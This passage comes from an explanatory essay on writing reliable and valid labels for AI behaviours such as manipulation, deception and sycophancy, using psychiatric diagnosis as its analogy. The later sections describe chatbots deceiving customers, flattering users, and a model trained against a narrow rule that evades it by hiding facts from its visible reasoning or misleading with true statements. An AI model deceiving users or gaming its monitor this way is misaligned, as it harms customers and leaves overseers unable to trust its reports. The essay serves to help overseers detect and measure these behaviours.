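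The second remedy was to rewrite the rule, as a government agency does when it issues detailed regulations under a vague law. A small model rewrote five rules, and the researchers tested the new versions on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version prohibited replies that "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

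The old wording is hard to apply to a reply about cooking pasta, which doesn't oppose torture because the subject never comes up. The new wording clearly allows that reply. But almost any ordinary reply satisfies the new rule, so judges could agree nearly all the time without reading closely. The result doesn't show that they would agree about replies that concern torture. The 12 "interpreters" in this test were also a single model following 12 different instructions. He and colleagues warn that rewriting can change what a rule means.

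### How much longer definitions help

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested much longer definitions at Cisco. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines and includes required elements, a decision procedure, exclusions and worked examples. A person decides what should count, and a model drafts the wording and checks it against the rest of the document.

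Six models labelled 1,200 real conversations for each of three categories, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full definition. Berlin and Swanda had not used these conversations to refine the definitions. In the most striking case, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 with the full one.

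Part of the fall in these raw disagreement rates may be because the long definition excludes fiction and hostility towards the AI, among other things. A label that applies to fewer conversations leaves fewer to disagree about. If two models each flag two conversations in 1,000 and have only one of those in common, they disagree on just two in 1,000, yet only half of each model's flags match the other's. A developer should therefore also look at positive agreement, which measures how often the flags match.

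People gained less from the long documents than models did. Three people who read the full definition of nonviolent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations from a safety benchmark, while three models disagreed on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 for people and 38 for models. Berlin and Swanda found that people sometimes reacted to alarming words without applying the exclusions, and they argue that nobody can keep such a long document in mind. This is a serious problem for concept-based supervision, because an overseer who can't apply the definition may correct a concept's score using a different meaning from the one the model learned.

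Gains elsewhere have been smaller or less clear. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), refined instructions raised agreement between AI raters, measured by intraclass correlation, only from 0.580 to 0.621. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models decide which rules a program could check and which need judgement. Adding boundary rules and examples reduced the share of disputed items by 30.9 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and 19.6 points for American financial rules, but didn't help with rules for AI agents. The paper reports better accuracy on some disputed items, but concludes that overall the models moved towards one another and away from the right answer.

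### Graders who change their criteria

A definition can also change while people are using it. Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), when nine developers graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Two had a criterion that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke this rule, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the same five wanted to add new criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake.

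Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift". The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered those criteria by grading. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The later criteria aren't always clearly better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some concerns became less common once people had reviewed outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. It raises the question of how much of the drift is a real change of mind and how much is a response to the particular outputs people saw.

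Newer tools encourage people to revise as they go. People using *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own rubrics by applying them to real writing. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), someone scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that the same loss is more dangerous for a child.

Redrafting a definition while labelling helps a team write a good definition, but it makes the labels inconsistent. If raters change their idea of manipulation halfway through 1,000 replies, the two halves follow different rules. A team should let raters revise the definition freely on a practice set, then settle on a definition and start labelling afresh. If it has to change the definition later, it should relabel the earlier replies and record which version each label follows.

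### A revision loop for AI labels

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual practice in labelling projects. Several raters label the same documents, the team measures their agreement, and it refines the guidelines until agreement is high enough. For a concept such as manipulation, a careful version has five steps:

1. **Draft.** The authors read at least 20 varied replies before writing anything. They then say what counts, what doesn't, and what to do when two labels fit, with an example on each side of the boundary.
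2. **Rate independently.** At least two people label a random sample without discussing it.
3. **Discuss the splits.** Each rater points to the words in the definition that decided the answer. The team sets aside slips and missing information, since rewording won't fix those.
4. **Revise.** Whoever is responsible for the concept decides the disputed cases, and the authors write the reasons into the definition as general rules.
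5. **Test.** New raters label new replies.

Models can help find cases for the third step. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human raters. On the tasks where people agreed more, the models' average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, was 0.075 for texts on which the three people agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. Texts that divide models are therefore likely to divide people, and a team can find them cheaply. The team should still start with a random sample, because this method misses any reply that all the models misjudge in the same way.

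For revising rubrics, *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) recommends sharpening the boundaries of existing criteria before adding new ones, merging two criteria only if they are true duplicates, and describing what is in the text rather than what should be there. To see what a rewrite has changed, a team can use a technique from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) and have a model write short scenarios that comply with one version of a rule but violate the other. The person responsible for the concept can then check whether each scenario is now classified as intended.

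### Testing the new definition on new cases

A team should measure improvement only on cases it did not use for redrafting. Suppose two raters have the same opinion of every reply, but each mislabels a random 10% of them. They will disagree on 18% of replies. If the team rewrites the definition and has the same raters relabel only those disputed replies, they will agree on 82% of them, even if the new wording changed nothing. Real improvements are also likely to look too large, because the team wrote the new definition with these replies in mind and the raters may remember discussing them.

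For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the three human raters then rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. But the raters were the paper's three authors, and they relabelled the same 100 texts, so new raters with new texts might show a smaller gain. The clearer instructions probably did help, since several of the models also agreed more with the human raters afterwards, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

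*Between the Commits* (2026) excluded the 166 items its researchers had looked at while refining their categories, and reported a kappa of 0.808 between two models on the remaining 512. This shows how consistently the models apply the final categories to new items, but not how much the refinement improved the categories. Measuring that improvement requires the comparison recommended earlier, in which separate groups of raters apply the old and new definitions to the same replies. The same experiment, with raters assigned at random, would have settled the argument about DSM-III, and for chatbot replies it needs only a few extra raters.

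Some disagreement will remain however many times a definition is revised. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several meanings, from vague ones, whose meaning is clear but whose boundary is not. A definition can specify which meaning is intended and still leave the boundary unclear. Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising until clearer instructions no longer settle disputes, then reporting a range that allows for the cases still in doubt.

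Suppose raters call 120 of 1,000 replies manipulative, but 80 replies are still ambiguous, including 30 of those 120. If none of the ambiguous replies count as manipulative, the rate is 9%, and if all of them count, it is 17%. A company that told its raters to answer "no" whenever they were unsure would report 9% and never see that the opposite instruction would have produced 17%.

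## Checking that a more reliable definition still captures the concept

Two nurses with thermometers will nearly always agree on whether a patient has a fever. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* uses fever as an example of a sign that clinicians can measure reliably without identifying a disease. Flu and malaria both cause fever, so patients who share it may need different treatments. A redrafted definition can likewise be reliable without capturing the concept if it relies on a sign that is easy to see but only loosely tied to that concept.

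### A stricter definition of "deceptive"

Suppose a company's raters keep disagreeing about whether its chatbot deceives customers. They have been asking whether each reply is an attempt to cause a false belief. The company replaces this with a rule that is easier to check: a reply is deceptive if it contradicts a statement in the model's visible reasoning. Here is what might happen to 1,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive in the original sense:

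| Kind of reply | Number | Deceptive in the original sense? | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states the truth and the reply contradicts it to mislead | 45 | Yes | Flagged |
| Reply misleads through true statements or omissions | 25 | Yes | Missed |
| Reasoning leaves out the fact that the reply misstates | 20 | Yes | Missed |
| Reasoning contains the same falsehood as the reply | 10 | Yes | Missed |
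| User asked for role-play or fiction | 12 | No | Flagged |
| Model corrects its reasoning or miscopies a figure | 8 | No | Flagged |
| Everything else | 880 | No | Passed |

Suppose that under the old definition each rater caught 70% of the deceptive replies and wrongly flagged one in 30 of the others, which gives the kappa of 0.44 from the earlier example. Under the new rule, raters only compare two pieces of text, so suppose they always agree and kappa is 1. Each rater now catches 45 of the 100 deceptive replies instead of 70. If raters used to catch every kind of deception equally often, each now catches about 14 replies they would have missed before, but misses about 39 they would have caught. Each rater's false alarms fall from 30 to 20.

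Gregory Carey and Irving Gottesman examined reliability and validity in yes-or-no ratings in a 1978 article on common misunderstandings about them. For such ratings, the correlation between a label and the truth is:

(s − f) × √(P(1 − P) / Q(1 − Q))

As before, s is the rater's detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. P is the share of all replies that are deceptive, and Q is the share that the rater flags. The correlation falls from 0.67 under the old definition to 0.52 under the new one, even though kappa more than doubles. Kappa rises because raters now make the same mistakes, such as never flagging replies that mislead through true statements.

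The new rule also depends on the model's written reasoning, which Asad and colleagues warn may not faithfully show how the model produced its answer. The rule could still be useful under a more accurate name, such as "contradicts its reasoning". Calling it "deceptive" would lead an overseer to think that the other 55 deceptive replies were honest.

### When questions become too alike

A company could add up the answers to several yes-or-no questions instead of using a single rule. Psychologists usually want the questions in a test to correlate, since unrelated questions are unlikely to measure the same thing. In 1954, Jane Loevinger used the name "attenuation paradox" for the finding that raising these correlations too far can make a test more reliable but less valid.

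*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) cites Ledyard Tucker's example of a test whose questions are all equally difficult and perfectly consistent. Anyone who gets one question right gets them all right. The only possible scores are zero and full marks, so the test can't distinguish between people within either group.

The same thing can happen with a manipulation rubric. Suppose replies fall evenly across ten levels of pressure on the user, and raters answer nine questions without error. In one version of the rubric, all nine answers switch from no to yes at level 6. In a graded version, one answer switches at level 2, another at level 3, and so on up to level 10. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of questions varies together, whereas Krippendorff's alpha compares raters. Cronbach's alpha is 1 for the first version and 0.90 for the graded one, but the total score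 correlates with the level of pressure at only 0.87 in the first version and at 1 in the graded one.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure of validity here because the relationship can be curved. With a more suitable measure, the paradox still appeared, but over a smaller range.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had to choose between consistency and coverage when they built a questionnaire about chatbot sycophancy. In three studies, 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The initial list had 30 statements, drawn partly from dictionary definitions. Two of those definitions say that sycophantic praise is insincere. The researchers dropped the statements about sincerity and naturalness because they did not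 relate consistently to the others and caused statistical problems. The final eight statements cover uncritical agreement, eagerness to please and excitement.

Dropping sincerity was reasonable, because a reader can hardly tell whether a chatbot means its praise. But the scale now measures something closer to effusive agreement than to sycophancy as those dictionaries define it.

The researchers then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations in which they had instructed the chatbot either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. The models separated the two kinds of chatbot far more sharply than people had, which Rehani and colleagues count as a success. In one study, people gave the flattering chatbots an average of 3.93 out of 5 for excitement and the challenging ones 3.51, while GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76. This wider gap may instead mean that the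 models formed one overall impression of each chatbot and let it influence every answer, which would make the eight statements more consistent but less informative. Comparing human and model ratings of the same conversations, one statement at a time, would help to test this.

### The 227 kinds of major depression

A definition that counts signs can group together very different cases. For a major depressive episode, a patient needs at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The number of ways to have five, six, seven, eight or nine of the symptoms is:

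126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

In 29 of these combinations, the patient has neither of the two core symptoms. That leaves 227 combinations that qualify.

No criterion appears in all 227 combinations. Two patients may share only one of the nine criteria, according to *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*, though two combinations drawn at random share 3.7 on average. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, note that three of the criteria include opposites, such as sleeping too little and too much. Two patients who share only the sleep criterion may therefore have no actual symptom in common.

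Real patients are more alike than this suggests. Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, analysed 2,496 patients who met the criteria in an American treatment trial. Of these, 91% had insomnia and 93% had sad mood, so two patients picked at random would both have sad mood about 87% of the time. The less common symptoms still vary a great deal. The paper cites another study that found 170 of the 227 combinations among 1,566 outpatients.

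Adding requirements doesn't necessarily make a group more uniform. The DSM defines a "melancholic" subgroup of depression that requires additional symptoms. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found 646 combinations of depressive and melancholic symptoms among 1,053 patients in this subgroup, or 0.61 per patient, compared with 0.62 for the other patients.

One illness can affect people differently, so this variety doesn't prove that the diagnosis is invalid, but it does mean that a treatment that helps some patients may not help others. A rubric for manipulation that requires at least two of five tactics has the same problem. Replies can meet that requirement in 26 ways, and two flagged replies may have no tactic in common. Training a chatbot to stop using guilt may therefore do nothing about replies that combine flattery with false urgency.

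### The dispute over checklists

In *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America*, Andreasen (2006) argues that explicit criteria also changed how American psychiatrists examined their patients. The developers of DSM-III meant the criteria as "gatekeepers", the minimum needed for a diagnosis. They warned in the introduction that most of the criteria had not yet been fully validated, and that clinicians would need more information to plan treatment. But training programmes treated the manual as a textbook. Students memorised the listed symptoms without learning about others, and taking a patient's history often meant completing a checklist. Andreasen concludes that psychiatry sacrificed validity for reliability.

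The article gives no measurements of how interviews changed, so it is better evidence of what one experienced psychiatrist observed than of how widespread the problem was. The concern still applies to labelling projects, because raters who have a list of five tactics may not notice a sixth, and may have nowhere to record it if they do. A company can add a box for anything suspicious that the definition doesn't cover, and use the answers when it next revises the definition.

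Regier and colleagues write that there can be no validity without reliability, in the sense that if clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, the patients they diagnose are unlikely to share a cause or respond alike to treatment.

Unreliable labels make it impossible to test validity only if clinicians agree no more often than chance. When they agree more often than that, a study can still test validity but needs more patients. The DSM-5 trials found a kappa of 0.28 for depression. At that kappa, one clinician's diagnosis could still correlate with the truth at up to 0.53, the square root of 0.28. A study looking for a weak link between depression and a gene would need about 3.6 times as many patients as it would with perfect diagnoses.

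Explicit criteria also make mistakes easier to find. Anyone can work out the 227 combinations that meet the later criteria, but no such count was possible for the general descriptions in DSM-II. Similarly, the company with the new rule for "deceptive" can list the kinds of deception that the rule misses.

### Valid categories and useful ones

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, use "valid" in a stricter sense than most researchers. They would call a category defined by its symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity", where few people fall, separates it from neighbouring conditions and from normality. A category can also be valid because of a more basic difference, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome. Most attempts to find zones of rarity between psychiatric disorders have failed, though Kendell and Jablensky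 stress that researchers have seldom done the right studies.

They call a diagnosis useful if it tells a clinician something important about a patient's likely future or response to treatment. Usefulness is a matter of degree and depends on the purpose. Schizophrenia may be an invaluable category to a psychiatrist planning treatment but of little use to a scientist studying the genetics of psychosis.

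"Manipulates the user" may well fail the stricter test, because pressure on a user can range gradually from encouragement to coercion. A company could check by having many raters place replies on a scale and seeing whether few fall in the middle. It shouldn't use its monitor's scores for this, because training a monitor on yes-or-no labels pushes its scores towards the two ends.

An overseer can use a concept that has no natural boundary. Kendell and Jablensky note that high blood pressure also shades gradually into normal blood pressure, and doctors choose a cut-off for practical reasons. But the overseer does need evidence that they can infer something from the label beyond what is already in its definition.

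### Four tests of a label

In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence that a diagnosis is valid: clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients, and family studies. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* describes Kenneth Kendler's expanded 1980 list, which includes whether patients keep the same diagnosis over time and how they respond to treatment. Four tests adapted from these lists are practical for AI labels: separation from neighbouring concepts, response to an intervention, stability across settings, and prediction of later behaviour.

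Evidence that a more reliable definition still captures the concept has to come from outside the definition. Kendell and Jablensky point out that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts patients' outcomes well largely because it already requires the illness to have persisted for some time. Similarly, a label for deception that applies only when a chatbot misleads a user in three separate turns will pick out persistent deceivers by definition.

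A label for deception should separate lies from honest mistakes, even when both produce the same words. *Rift* (2026) tests whether residual rank, a measure of a model's internal activity, can do this. In two small GPT-2 models, residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high when the model was deceptive as when it gave the same wrong answers naively. In three newer models told to role-play deception, it was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on every fact tested. In the smallest model, however, residual rank failed to distinguish deception from uncertainty when the answers compared were not to the same question. This is a serious weakness because a monitor has to judge single replies.

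Rehani and colleagues tested their sycophancy scale on an easier distinction. In one study, chatbots instructed to flatter and agree scored 4.09 out of 5, compared with 2.70 for those instructed to challenge the user. This shows that the scale separates sycophancy from its opposite. A harder test would be to include a chatbot that agrees because the user is right. It could also score as sycophantic, because supporting the user's view and not questioning their assumptions both raise the score.

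Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this harder distinction in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They took simple arithmetic and factual questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, then added a claim by the user. They counted agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true one as genuine, and labelled exaggerated praise separately. For each behaviour, they found a direction in the model's activations by subtracting the average activations without the behaviour from the average with it.

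In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, these directions separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly, with an AUROC score above 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers added or subtracted one direction while the model was answering, the matching behaviour changed a lot and the other two changed little. The same pattern appeared in two smaller models. A developer who stops a model from agreeing with false claims may therefore leave its flattery unchanged, and "sycophancy" may be too broad a label for checking the result.

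In the experiment, sycophantic agreement always came with a wrong answer and genuine agreement with a right one, so the directions may partly reflect whether the answer was true. Vennemeyer and colleagues say it is still an open question how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Their definition also requires that there be a correct answer, which many conversations about relationships or moral choices don't have.

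A company can test how a model responds to an intervention without access to the model's activations. For the shop's chatbot that wrongly says a warranty covers water damage, the company could run the same conversation 100 times with an instruction to maximise sales and 100 times without it. If the false claim appears 40 times with the instruction and 38 times without, the chatbot has probably learned an outdated policy. If it appears 40 times with the instruction and 5 times without, deception is a much better explanation. Raters' "deceptive" labels should be common only in the second case.

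Researchers test stability by applying a label or detector in settings other than the one where they developed it. In *Rift*, a probe trained on deception about one subject worked perfectly on another for all six pairings of geography, science and history. But *Rift* concedes that the probe may have learned the prompts' template, so a stricter test would change the wording as well as the subject.

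In a prediction test, researchers must watch what the model does next. Asad and colleagues asked models how confident they were about defending an answer, but acknowledge that this differs from observing them when they are challenged. The company could show the shop's chatbot the correct policy and ask it to check its claim. If the label is valid, chatbots whose replies were labelled deceptive should repeat or disguise the false claim more often than those that made honest mistakes.

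### Training a model against a narrow definition

A label that passes these tests may fail them after the company uses it in training. Suppose the company penalises every reply that contradicts the model's visible reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, but also by leaving the relevant fact out of its reasoning, repeating the reply's falsehood there, or misleading the customer with true statements. The penalty therefore doesn't favour honesty over the other three.

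In the table of 1,000 replies, 45 were deceptive and contradicted the reasoning. Suppose training reduces these to 5, but 30 of the other 40 are still deceptive in one of the ways that the rule doesn't cover. The kind of deception the company measures has fallen by 89%, but total deception has fallen only from 100 replies to 90. Kappa doesn't reveal this, because raters still agree on every reply.

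Asking the model what it believes may not reveal the problem either. Asad and colleagues warn that this method can miss falsehoods that a model confidently endorses. They also did not test models trained to manipulate their reports or evade the monitor.

The company therefore needs a measure of deception that it never uses in training. It could write scenarios in which it controls what facts the chatbot has and what incentive the chatbot has to misstate them, then have people judge whether a customer would come away with a false belief that the chatbot could have prevented. If contradictions fall by 89% but deception in these scenarios falls by only 10%, the chatbot has mostly learned to comply with the wording of the rule. If the company then trains the chatbot on these scenarios, it will need new ones for the next check.
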